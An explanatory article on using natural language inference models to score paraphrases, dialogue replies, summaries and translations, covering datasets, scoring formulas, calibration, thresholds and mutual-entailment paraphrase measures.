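# Using natural language inference to score paraphrases, dialogue and generated text

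## What natural language inference is and why it is used to score text

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. The text taken as given is the premise, and the text judged against it is the hypothesis. For example, the premise "Maria sold her bicycle on Tuesday and took the bus home" entails the hypothesis "Maria used public transport", since anyone who accepts the first sentence would accept the second. It contradicts "Maria walked home" and is neutral towards "Maria needed the money", since nothing in the premise settles whether she did. The task began as a test of language understanding, but researchers now also use it to score text. An NLI scorer is a metric that gives an NLI model a generated text together with the text it ought to agree with, and turns the model's judgement into a score.

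Entailment in natural language inference is looser than in logic. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the first contest in the task for PASCAL, a European research network. Their working definition, in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), is that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, using ordinary background knowledge. The hypothesis only has to be highly probable. In one of their pairs, the text describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The pair counts as entailment even though he could in theory have survived until 1994 before dying of his wounds.

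A model returns probabilities as well as a label. The neural network takes in both texts and ends in three raw numbers, one per label, which a function called softmax turns into three probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(\text{entailment}) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_N}+e^{z_C}}$$

and likewise for neutral and contradiction. Raw numbers of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The first of these probabilities is the entailment score.

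### Where the models learn the labels

NLI models learn from sentence pairs that people wrote for the purpose. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used the same approach for MultiNLI, whose 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres of written and spoken English,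 including government reports and telephone calls. The workers' writing habits left patterns in the hypotheses, known as annotation artifacts, that partly reveal the label.

"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by tying each pair of sentences in SNLI to a single photographed scene, so the contradiction labels are based on the assumption that both sentences describe the same event. This assumption suits a summary and its source better than two turns of a conversation, where the speakers may have moved on to a different event.

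People also don't fully agree on the labels. Four more workers relabelled about a tenth of SNLI, giving each of those examples five labels. At least three labels matched in 98% of cases, but all five matched in only 58%. The results for MultiNLI were almost the same. Agreement in SNLI was weakest on neutral, with a kappa (a measure that discounts agreement by chance) of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for contradiction. This is awkward for scoring, because plausible content that a system has made up should be labelled neutral.

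Two later collections target weaknesses in models trained on SNLI and similar data. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to write hypotheses that a current model would mislabel, then had others check the labels. They ran three rounds against progressively stronger models, using longer premises than SNLI's, and collected 162,865 training pairs. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 92.6% on SNLI but 31.1% on the new test set, where guessing gives 33%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the test set contains only pairs that a model of this general type had already mislabeled.

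*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) builds a dataset, VitaminC, from Wikipedia edits that change a fact. For example, when an editor raised the sales figure for the Prius from 4.7 to 5.264 million, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and a second claim for which the reverse holds. Together with some artificial edits, this gave nearly 489,000 pairs, labelled "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information", which correspond to the three NLI labels. A model trained on an older fact-checking dataset changed its verdict on only 56% of these near-identical pairs. Adding VitaminC to its training raised the figure to 86%.

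### Why counting shared words is not enough

The older way to score a generated text is to compare it with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same input. BLEU, devised for translation, computes the share of the generated text's single words that also occur in a reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four consecutive words. It then combines the four shares and lowers the result if the generated text is too short. *ROUGE* (2004), a family of measures for summaries, counts the runs, sequences and pairs of words that a generated summary shares with summaries written by people.

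*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives a pair on which such counting goes wrong: "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". All six words match, as do two of the five two-word runs, but the flights go in opposite directions. *Machine Translation Evaluation Using Bi-directional Entailment* (Khobragade, Patel and colleagues, 2019) gives the opposite case. "Yoga is used to calm down body and mind" means the same as "Yoga helps you relax, physically and mentally", but the sentences share only the words "yoga" and "and", and no two-word runs.

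Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca tested in the PASCAL contest whether BLEU could recognise entailment. They computed BLEU between text and hypothesis and declared an entailment whenever the score passed a fixed threshold. On the 800 test pairs, half of them entailments, the method was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The contest pairs were harder for BLEU than ordinary text would be, because the organisers had told annotators to avoid a close match between entailment and word overlap. On development pairs from news articles about the same story, where sentences that share words also tend to share meaning, the method was right 77% of the time.

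BLEU can mislead even in machine translation, the task it was designed for. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) showed in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a higher score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. BLEU also needs references, which are expensive, and Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that creating them for dialogue is not simple. An NLI scorer can often do without references because it can use the source document or the conversation so far as the premise.

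### Entailment has a direction

Entailment can hold from one text to another without holding in reverse. Similarity is symmetric, even if we replace BLEU's word matching with a comparison of meanings, such as the distance between vectors representing the two texts. In an example from *Robust Machine Translation Evaluation with Entailment Features*, by Padó, Galley and colleagues (2009), "Three aid workers were kidnapped by pirates" entails "Three aid workers were kidnapped", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one because it does not identify the kidnappers. A similarity score would show only that the sentences are close, whereas checking entailment in both directions also shows which one has the extra content.

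Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, put the relation in logical terms. Let $\phi_T$ and $\phi_H$ stand for the meanings of text and hypothesis, and $B$ for the knowledge that speakers share. The text entails the hypothesis when

$$(\phi_T \wedge B) \models \phi_H$$

that is, when the hypothesis is true in every case in which the text and the shared knowledge are both true. Two texts are paraphrases when this holds both ways round, a condition also known as mutual entailment. A good deal hangs on $B$. Suppose it contains only the rule that whatever a person paints is that person's work. Then "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci", while the reverse fails, because a work could also be a sculpture. Readers who know that the Mona Lisa is a painting would accept both directions.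 An NLI model has no explicit $B$, only whatever its training has left in it.

Which directions a scorer should check depends on what the text is for:

| Use | Premise | Hypothesis | Directions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The original, then the paraphrase | The paraphrase, then the original | Both |
| Dialogue | Earlier turns, or known facts about the speaker | The new response | One: from the history to the response |
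| Summary | The source document, or a part of it | The summary, or one sentence of it | One: from the source to the summary |
| Text from data | The input facts put into sentences, then the generated text | The generated text, then the input facts | Both |

A summary should leave things out, so it need not entail its source. Text generated from data, however, usually has to state all the facts in the data. Checking whether the data entails the text finds hallucinations (content that the input does not support), and checking whether the text entails the data finds omissions.

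*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) collects typical failures. In one, a chatbot whose profile includes two cats replies that it has no pets. In another, a system receives Frank Lino's name, birth date and birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo", and describes him as a criminal defense attorney. The survey calls a statement that conflicts with the source an intrinsic error, and one that the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic error. These correspond to the NLI labels contradiction and neutral, which is much of the reason to use NLI to detect them. Faithfulness here means that the source supports a statement, whether or not the statement is true. A summary that adds a true statement about vaccine trials in China to an article that never mentions them is unfaithful.

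### Measuring a scorer against people

Researchers evaluate a scorer by how well it agrees with human judgements. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on faithful examples and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so a scorer that labels everything faithful gets 50% even if nine examples in ten are faithful. ROC AUC is the probability that the scorer ranks a random faithful example above a random unfaithful one. It needs no threshold between "faithful" and "unfaithful", and random guessing gives 0.5. When people have graded the examples on a scale, researchers measure the correlation between the scores and the human ratings. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only their order.

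*SANE* (2026) studies language-model judges, which are general language models prompted to grade a text. It uses ROC AUC to measure how well each of 11 judges separates faithful from unfaithful text, then uses rank correlation to check whether an automatically generated test suite puts the judges in the same order.

Researchers can compute a correlation over single sentences or over whole systems, giving each system one overall score. System-level correlations vary widely when there are only a few systems.

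### From the entailment contests to current scorers

The organisers of the 2005 contest already saw entailment as a way to score translations. They reasoned that a correct translation means the same as the reference, so each should entail the other, and translations supplied one of the seven groups of pairs in their dataset. Systems were not yet accurate enough for this, with overall accuracies mostly between 50% and 60%. That first contest had only two labels, entailment and its absence. Giampiccolo, Magnini and Dagan (2006), in *The third PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, added a pilot task that separated contradictions from cases the text does not settle. Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues report in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that by the fifth edition the contest had both a two-way and a three-way task.

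Padó and colleagues turned the idea into a working translation metric. Their program parsed the candidate and the reference, aligned their words, and computed 70 features of the match in both directions, such as whether the two sentences agree in negation or in who did what to whom. A regression then predicted human ratings on a seven-point scale. One garbled translation from Urdu contained many of the right words. It scored 1 from human raters, 4.5 from METEOR (a metric based on word matching), and 1.2 from the entailment metric. Over all Urdu sentences, the entailment metric had a Spearman correlation of 0.545 with human ratings, against 0.501 for a combination of four conventional metrics. It also beat that combination on Chinese and Arabic, though METEOR did slightly better on those two languages. Combining the conventional and entailment features gave the best result on all three languages,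 so each set evidently captured something the other missed.

A decade later, Khobragade and colleagues no longer needed hand-made features. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI, converted the entailment probability $P$ in each direction to odds, $P/(1-P)$, and multiplied the two. Probabilities of 0.8 both ways give 4 × 4 = 16, while 0.8 one way and 0.2 the other give 4 × 0.25 = 1. On translations into English from a 2014 competition, the averaged scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.957 with human ratings, against 0.871 for BLEU. On 2017 data the figures were 0.956 and 0.932, and one rival metric reached 0.960. All of these correlations are over whole systems. The product also gives a low score to a translation that is merely more general than the reference, though the researchers noticed that human raters did not always mark such translations down.

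In summarisation, entailment had a clearer advantage. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) compared several metrics with human ratings of faithfulness and found a moderate correlation for entailment scores. ROUGE and BERTScore, which matches words by learned vectors, both correlated very weakly. *FFCI* (2020) lists the correlation for entailment as 0.431 and reports 0.131 from its own run of BERTScore against the reference summaries. Even with a correlation of 0.431, entailment scores rank many summaries differently from human raters.

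NLI scorers remain in use in 2026, often to check the output of far larger models. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small NLI model to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the trial record as premise and each sentence of the summary as hypothesis. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses NLI as its main measure in finding which parts of an input a generated sentence depends on. Its method runs the language model again on a selection of the input and tests whether the new text still entails the old sentence.

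The main alternative to natural language inference is now to use language models as judges. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) had two models, DeepSeek and GLM, grade texts generated from knowledge graphs, which are collections of linked facts. Both judges ranked prompted models above models fine-tuned for the task, whereas T5, a fine-tuned model, mostly ranked first on metrics that compare the text with a reference. In a hand-checked sample, people marked 14 of the T5 outputs as unfaithful. Each judge caught 11 of them, but DeepSeek also raised ten false alarms and GLM raised three. The two judges agreed with each other much less often on the prompted models' outputs.

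## Turning three label probabilities into one score

An NLI model assigns a pair of texts probabilities for entailment ($e$), neutral ($n$) and contradiction ($c$), but a metric needs a single number. The simplest scorers use $e$ alone. Others use $1-c$, $e-c$, or only the label with the highest probability.

The choice can reverse the order of two outputs. Suppose a source reports that a firm opened a factory in Leeds in 2019. Output A adds that the firm did so to meet growing demand, and output B puts the opening "around 2020". With invented but plausible probabilities, the scores are:

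| Formula | A: $e$ = 0.30, $n$ = 0.65, $c$ = 0.05 | B: $e$ = 0.48, $n$ = 0.10, $c$ = 0.42 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 0.30 | 0.48 | B |
| $1-c$ | 0.95 | 0.58 | A |
| $e-c$ | 0.25 | 0.06 | A |
| $e/(e+c)$ | 0.86 | 0.53 | A |
| Top label | neutral | entailment | B |

The formulas differ mainly in how much credit they give to neutral. Since $1-c$ equals $e+n$, it gives neutral as much credit as entailment. Using $e$ alone gives it none. The difference $e-c$ lies halfway between, since rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives

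$$\frac{e-c+1}{2} = e+\frac{n}{2}$$

The ratio $e/(e+c)$ ignores neutral, so it becomes erratic when neutral dominates. With $e$ = 0.02 and $c$ = 0.01, it is 0.67, even though the model puts 97% on neutral. Using only the top label discards the probabilities, so a label with probability 0.40 can count the same as one with 0.99.

### What neutral should count as

In a summary, a neutral label should count against the output, because an invented detail is an error even if the source doesn't contradict it. *Faithful by Design* supports using entailment as the score. On 51 clinical trial summaries, mean entailment had a rank correlation of 0.304 with human faithfulness scores, and mean contradiction did worse. However, the NLI scores agreed least with human judgments on unsupported claims, which should be labeled neutral.

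Entailment also worked best for detecting factual errors in individual claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer the same question ten more times and tested whether the new answers entailed each claim in the original one. For all five language models and both question sets, $e$ separated correct from incorrect claims better than $1-c$ or $e/(e+c)$. A neutral result here means that the model did not repeat the claim, which suggests the claim may be wrong. When they averaged the claim scores into one score per answer, though, $1-c$ correlated better with factuality than $e$ on one of the two question sets.

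Replies in conversation normally include content that the source doesn't support. *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot whose source text says that American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes. The chatbot replies that it loves American pancakes and that they are like Scotch ones. The source doesn't support the first claim, so strictly the reply is neutral, but annotators disregarded the personal remark and marked the reply faithful. On the dataset with this example, the word "I" had almost no correlation with the human labels (−0.03) but a correlation of −0.32 with an ordinary NLI model's entailment scores, because the model tended to give lower scores to replies containing small talk.

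### Testing the formulas on translations and summaries

Chen and Eger (2022) compared five formulas in *MENLI*: $e$, $-c$, $e-n$, $e-c$ and $e-n-2c$. Using $-c$ ranks outputs exactly as $1-c$ does. The formula $e-n$ is odd because it gives a purely neutral pair −1 and a purely contradictory pair 0. Chen and Eger tried each formula with the output as hypothesis, with the output as premise, and with the probabilities averaged over both directions, for a total of 15 combinations. The output is paired with a reference in the reference-based variant and with the source in the source-based variant, which needs a multilingual NLI model for translation.

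For translation, averaging $e$ over both directions worked well in both variants. For summaries with a reference, the best choice was $e-c$ with the summary as premise. For summaries judged against their source, the best choice was $-c$, though the researchers tested only the direction from source to summary. This is surprising if unsupported content counts as an error, because $-c$ penalizes only contradiction. One likely reason is that the NLI models had learned from short sentences, so their entailment scores are less reliable when the premise is a whole article. The researchers picked the formulas on the same data they used for evaluation, but when they picked them on the other datasets, average results changed by less than 4%.

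Chen and Eger tested robustness with items in which similarity of wording conflicts with similarity of meaning. Each item has an anchor text, a paraphrase of it in different words, and a near-copy containing an error. A metric passes if it scores the paraphrase higher than the near-copy, so the test needs no human ratings. In one item, the anchor is about Freedom House downgrading Mali to "not free", and the near-copy replaces "Mali" with "Melissa". BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, gave the paraphrase 0.787 and the near-copy 0.834. The NLI scorer gave them 0.983 and 0.030. Nine of the twelve error types change the content, such as an altered number or an added negation, and three damage only the fluency. For source-based translation, the metric has to score a human translation above a machine translation with an inserted error.

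The results for translation with a reference show a trade-off:

| Metric | Accuracy on the adversarial test | Pearson correlation with raters, single sentences | Pearson correlation with raters, whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI scorer (RoBERTa) | 85.0% | 0.451 | 0.756 |
| NLI scorer (DeBERTa) | 86.6% | 0.439 | 0.770 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 0.708 | 0.807 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 0.620 | 0.799 |
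| BLEU | 32.9% | 0.380 | 0.757 |

The NLI scorers reached 92% on content errors alone but were mostly near chance on fluency errors. They were weaker without a reference. The better multilingual scorer got 79.3% on the adversarial test, compared with 76.8% for COMET, a trained translation metric. But its correlation with raters on single sentences was only 0.149, compared with 0.620 for COMET.

NLI scorers did better on summaries. Averaged over several references, the DeBERTa scorer's Kendall correlation with ratings of consistency was 0.706, compared with 0.221 for BERTScore. For coherence, BERTScore did better, with 0.618 against 0.250, as one would expect when the NLI score measures whether facts agree and ignores coherence. When summaries were compared with the source alone, the RoBERTa scorer passed 72% of the adversarial items and the best conventional metric passed 43%, but the conventional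 metric agreed better with the human ratings on average.

Since the two kinds of metric fail in different places, Chen and Eger combined them in a weighted average:

$$C = w\,N + (1-w)\,M$$

Here $N$ is the NLI score and $M$ is the other metric, both rescaled so that the lowest score in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For translation, the best weights were 0.2 to 0.3, which improved agreement with raters by 5–6% and adversarial accuracy by 14–16%. For summaries, the best weight was 0.8. In the final version of the paper, Chen and Eger (2023) report overall gains of 15–30% in robustness and 5–30% in quality on standard benchmarks. These gains are relative, so a rise in correlation from 0.57 to 0.61 counts as about 8%.

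The robustness figures depend on how hard the test is. In an easier test by Karpinska and colleagues, where the correct text could be worded more like the reference, recent translation metrics mostly scored above 95%. The advantage of NLI is therefore largest when a wrong output looks more like the reference than a correct one does.

### Adapting a small model to dialogue

Steen and colleagues addressed the pancake problem by changing the training data. They wrote ten phrases that should not affect faithfulness, such as "I am not sure, but" and "I love that!", and put a random one before each hypothesis in Adversarial NLI, leaving the label unchanged. They then fine-tuned an existing NLI model on the original and altered pairs, about 326,000 in total. This trained the model to ignore such remarks without adding computation at scoring time.

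Steen and colleagues also made two changes to the scoring. First, they replaced $e$ with $e-c$. About 2,700 faithful outputs had an entailment score near 0, and $e$ alone could not separate them from unfaithful outputs with similarly low scores. The model labelled almost all of these faithful outputs neutral, while nearly everything it labelled a contradiction was unfaithful. A high $c$ is therefore better evidence of an error than a low $e$. Second, they used Monte-Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network, normally only during training. They left it on while scoring, ran each pair 15 times and averaged the results, which approximates an ensemble of slightly different models without training more than one.

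They tested the changes on TRUE, a benchmark by Honovich and colleagues (2022), using nine of its datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. DialFact is one of the dialogue datasets. The table gives ROC AUC multiplied by 100.

| Model | Average over nine datasets | DialFact |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Gain from $e-c$ alone | +1.9 | +9.1 |
| Gain from added phrases alone | +1.6 | +3.3 |
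| Gain from dropout alone | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| All three changes | 83.2 | 92.5 |

Most of the benefit is in dialogue. On summaries, using $e-c$ changed results by between −0.8 and +1.2, and an NLI model with 11 billion parameters still scored higher on all five datasets. The added phrases also lowered the result on one dialogue dataset, BEGIN, where personal remarks happen to correlate with unfaithful labels. Steen and colleagues attribute this correlation to one of the two systems that wrote the replies, which probably produced more personal remarks and also more made-up content.

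The adapted model averages 83.2 with 350 million parameters, compared with 81.5 for the larger model, which has 11 billion. Dropout requires 15 times as much computation, however, and leaving it out lowers the average only to 82.7, so a single pass with the other two changes is the better choice for most uses. The choice of phrases matters somewhat. With five phrases drawn at random instead of all ten, the average over ten retrained models was also 82.7, compared with 82.1 with no added phrases.

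### Why 0.9 is not a 90% chance of being right

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with probability 0.7, it should get 70 correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{b_k}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(k)-\text{conf}(k)\bigr|$$

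where $b_k$ is the number of predictions in bin $k$. If half of all predictions have a confidence of 0.9 but only 70% of them are correct, that bin adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

NLI models can look well calibrated by this measure. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found an error of 1.9% for RoBERTa trained and tested on SNLI. On MultiNLI, which it had not trained on, accuracy fell from 91% to 79% and the calibration error rose to 3.6%. Temperature scaling is a simple remedy that divides the model's raw numbers by a constant $T$ before the softmax. If the raw numbers are 3 for entailment and 1 and 0 for the other labels, setting $T$ = 2 lowers the entailment score from 0.844 to 0.629. The top label stays the same, but the pair no longer passes a threshold of 0.8.

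Those errors were calculated as if each pair had one correct label. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used pairs that 100 people had labelled. If 60 of them chose entailment, a calibrated model should give it a probability of 0.6. By this standard, the error was 27.8% for RoBERTa and 36.0% for DeBERTa, and was still 10.6% and 11.6% after temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels. Fitting the temperature to one randomly drawn annotator's label per pair reduced the error to about 3%. Annotators disagreed unusually often about these pairs, so the gap on ordinary text should be smaller. But readers can still disagree about a pair that gets a high entailment score.

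Using the score to predict something other than an NLI label adds another source of miscalibration. *HalluScan* (2026) used NLI to detect hallucinations in language-model output and measured a calibration error of 0.368. About 74% of the scores lay between 0.9 and 1.0, whatever the true label.

Asking a general language model for the probabilities doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label is entailment and 0.42 to the statement that it is not, although the two should sum to one. A trained classifier's three probabilities always sum to one, so $1-c$ at least has a consistent meaning with a classifier.

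### Why a threshold that works on one dataset can fail on another

To accept or reject outputs, a user has to set a threshold on the score, and the share of accepted outputs that are faithful depends on how common errors are. Suppose a scorer gives at least 0.9 to 80% of faithful outputs and 20% of unfaithful ones on each of two sets of news summaries in TRUE. In SummEval, 81.6% of the examples are faithful, so about 95% of the outputs scoring at least 0.9 would be faithful. In MNBM, only 10.2% of the examples are faithful, so about 31% of the outputs scoring at least 0.9 would be faithful.

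*Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) tested how well thresholds transfer between datasets in TRUE by fitting each scorer's threshold on eight datasets and applying it to the ninth. The 11-billion-parameter NLI model had the best average ROC AUC, 81.5, but its accuracy was 74.0%, below the 75.0% of a scorer that generates and answers questions. Opitz suggests that the clustering of the NLI model's scores near 0 and 1 makes it harder to find a threshold that works on other datasets.

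On SummEval, BLEURT's accuracy was 18.4%, exactly the share of unfaithful summaries, so the imported threshold evidently labelled almost every summary unfaithful. BLEU reached 89.8% on MNBM in the same way, although its ROC AUC there was 49.3, no better than guessing. Plain accuracy is high when the threshold happens to suit the mix of examples. Balanced accuracy would have been near 50% for both metrics.

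The best threshold also depends on the texts. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) found that the best thresholds for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles differed from those for XSum, a set of very short BBC summaries, so a single threshold may give poor results on at least one of them. Bouchard and colleagues saw smaller losses when they moved a threshold for claim-level entailment between their two question sets. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.840 to 0.812 in one direction and from 0.844 to 0.829 in the other. But this was an easy case, because the same language model had written both sets of answers, with similar error rates.

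A threshold tuned for one scorer can perform much worse on another. When Bouchard and colleagues applied a threshold tuned for a similarity score to sentence-level entailment, F1 fell from 0.625 to 0.403. Changing the formula also changes the scorer. With a threshold of 0.5, the Leeds summary that mentions growing demand fails when scored by $e$ (0.30) but passes when scored by $1-c$ (0.95).

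## Scoring paraphrases by entailment in both directions

Under the logical definition, two sentences are paraphrases if each entails the other. An NLI model can therefore score a pair by judging it in both orders and giving a high score only if it finds entailment both times. How well this works depends on the model and on whether what people call "the same meaning" matches this definition.

Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, tested the definition on 520 pairs of sentences about education, technology and language. Ten crowdworkers judged each pair for each relation, in separate tasks so that one answer would not influence another. For paraphrase, they said whether the sentences meant approximately the same thing. For entailment, they said whether the first sentence made the second true, and the researchers posted every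 pair in both orders. A relation counted if at least six of the ten workers saw it. Of the 160 pairs judged to be paraphrases, 64% entailed each other, 28% had entailment in one direction only, and 8% had none.

One pair with no entailment was "All around the world, girls have higher chance of getting a good school education" and "Girls get a good school education everywhere". Eight in ten workers called these paraphrases, but most workers rejected entailment in each direction. Having a higher chance of a good education is not the same as getting one. Workers evidently disregarded this difference when asked about approximate meaning but noticed it when asked whether one sentence followed from the other.

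The definition is much more accurate in the other direction, as 94% of the mutually entailing pairs were also paraphrases. One exception was "Reading the Bible requires studying Latin" and "The Bible is written in Latin". The workers thought each sentence entailed the other, but the two are about different things.

By these figures, requiring entailment in both directions would miss 36% of the paraphrases even if the NLI model matched the workers' entailment labels perfectly, although 94% of the accepted pairs would be paraphrases. Accepting entailment in either direction would find 92% of the paraphrases, but only about three quarters of the accepted pairs would be paraphrases. These results depend on the loose instruction, and people told to look for exactly the same meaning would presumably have agreed with the entailment labels more often.

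### Reading the two directions

As with text generated from data, one direction detects added content and the other detects lost content. Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger (2022), in *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation*, combine the two labels as follows:

| Original as premise | Paraphrase as premise | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Same meaning |
| Entailment | Neutral | The paraphrase lost content or is more general |
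| Neutral | Entailment | The paraphrase added content or is more specific |
| Neutral | Neutral | Neither text contains the other |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | The texts conflict |

They treat any other combination as invalid. For example, if one text entails another, the second should not contradict the first, so a prediction of entailment in one direction and contradiction in the other points to a mistake by the model.

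To get a single score, a metric has to combine the two entailment probabilities. Suppose the original is "The ferry to Bastia leaves at noon on Fridays". With invented probabilities, four ways of combining them give:

| Paraphrase | Original as premise | Paraphrase as premise | Minimum | Product | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On Fridays the Bastia ferry departs at 12" | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
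| "The Bastia ferry leaves around midday on Fridays" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| "There is a ferry to Bastia on Fridays" | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| "The ferry to Bastia leaves at noon on Fridays and takes four hours" | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The minimum, the product and the harmonic mean all give low scores to the sentence that drops the departure time and to the one that adds the length of the crossing. The arithmetic mean gives both 0.52, so they would pass a threshold of 0.5. The product of two moderate probabilities is lower than either one, so at the same threshold it would reject "around midday". A combined score doesn't show whether a paraphrase lost content or added it, so anyone who wants to correct the text needs both probabilities.

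Checking entailment in both directions also gives the model two chances to make a mistake. The classifier that Sancheti and colleagues trained was right on 92.3% of single judgements across its test sets. It was right 81.6% of the time when they used it in both directions to determine the relation between descriptions of pictures and videos. They also hand-labelled 50 pairs from ParaBank, a large paraphrase collection, and agreed with the classifier on 78% of them.

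### The Mutual Implication Score

Researchers can train a model to combine the two directions instead of choosing a formula. Babakov, Dale and colleagues did this for their Mutual Implication Score in *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer* (2022). They started with a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, Adversarial NLI and a fact-checking dataset. The model processes the pair in both orders, and a classifier computes one score from the two resulting internal representations, placed side by side. They trained the classifier and the last layer of the original model on Quora Question Pairs, a collection of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not, and kept the other layers frozen.

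The comparison covered 57 measures on nine paraphrase datasets and ten style transfer datasets. Style transfer means rewriting a text in another style, such as making formal sentences informal. The table gives average Spearman correlations with human judgements.

| Measure | Paraphrases | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual Implication Score | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| The same NLI model without the extra training, mean of both directions | 0.59 | 0.47 |
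| Best model trained to score similarity regardless of order | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best measure comparing separately computed sentence vectors | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Best measure based on shared words or characters | 0.42 | 0.41 |

On paraphrases, most of the advantage comes from using NLI in both directions, and the trained layer adds only 0.02. The layer adds more on style transfer, where the untrained version is weaker. Among the simple formulas, the arithmetic mean did best in preliminary experiments, even though it is the most lenient towards one-way entailment. This would make sense if people often accept pairs with entailment in only one direction as paraphrases, as they did in the study by Gold and colleagues.

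The score had the highest average on paraphrases but did not come first on any single paraphrase dataset, so its main strength is consistency. It did worst on rewrites that change a text's sentiment, where its correlation was 0.28 and BLEURT's was 0.39. Turning a complaint into praise changes what the text states, so strict mutual entailment is the wrong requirement for this task. BLEURT also did better on rewrites that remove toxic language, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.50 for the entailment score.

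Developers usually want to rank whole systems, and the Mutual Implication Score and BLEURT both did this well. On six style-transfer datasets, the average rank correlation with human rankings was 0.93 for the Mutual Implication Score, 0.92 for BLEURT and 0.10 for BLEU. However, BLEURT identified the best system on five of the six datasets, and the Mutual Implication Score on only three.

### Paying people to write difficult paraphrases

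Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, used mutual entailment to build a dataset. They wanted pairs of sentences that entail each other but differ as much as possible in wording and structure. They showed crowdworkers a sentence, asked for a rewrite, and paid up to a dollar for each submission according to

$$\text{reward} = \frac{mi}{\left(1+e^{5\cdot\text{BLEURT}}\right)^2}$$

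Here $mi$ is 1 if an NLI model finds entailment in both directions and 0 otherwise. BLEURT, which usually gives scores between −2.2 and 1.1, measures how similar the sentences look. At a BLEURT score of −0.5 the formula pays 85 cents, at 0 it pays 25 cents, and at 0.5 about half a cent. Applied to four attempts from the dataset, it gives:

| Sentence | Attempt | BLEURT | Mutual entailment, according to the model | Reward |
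|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can we please get out of here?" | "is it okay if we please go?" | −0.064 | Yes | $0.34 |
| "Treatment successful." | "The treatment was succesful." | −0.871 | Yes | $0.97 |
| "Break a leg!" | "Fracture a leg!" | 0.408 | Yes | $0.01 |
| "You're crying." | "I did not cry" | −1.366 | No | $0.00 |

The attempt with the highest reward added two small words and a spelling mistake, so a low BLEURT score does not guarantee an inventive paraphrase.

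The workers made 5,007 attempts. The NLI model classified 65% of them as mutually entailing, and 53% also had a BLEURT score low enough to pass. Nighojkar and Licato then trained T5, a text-generating model, on the same reward, but only 6% to 9% of its attempts passed.

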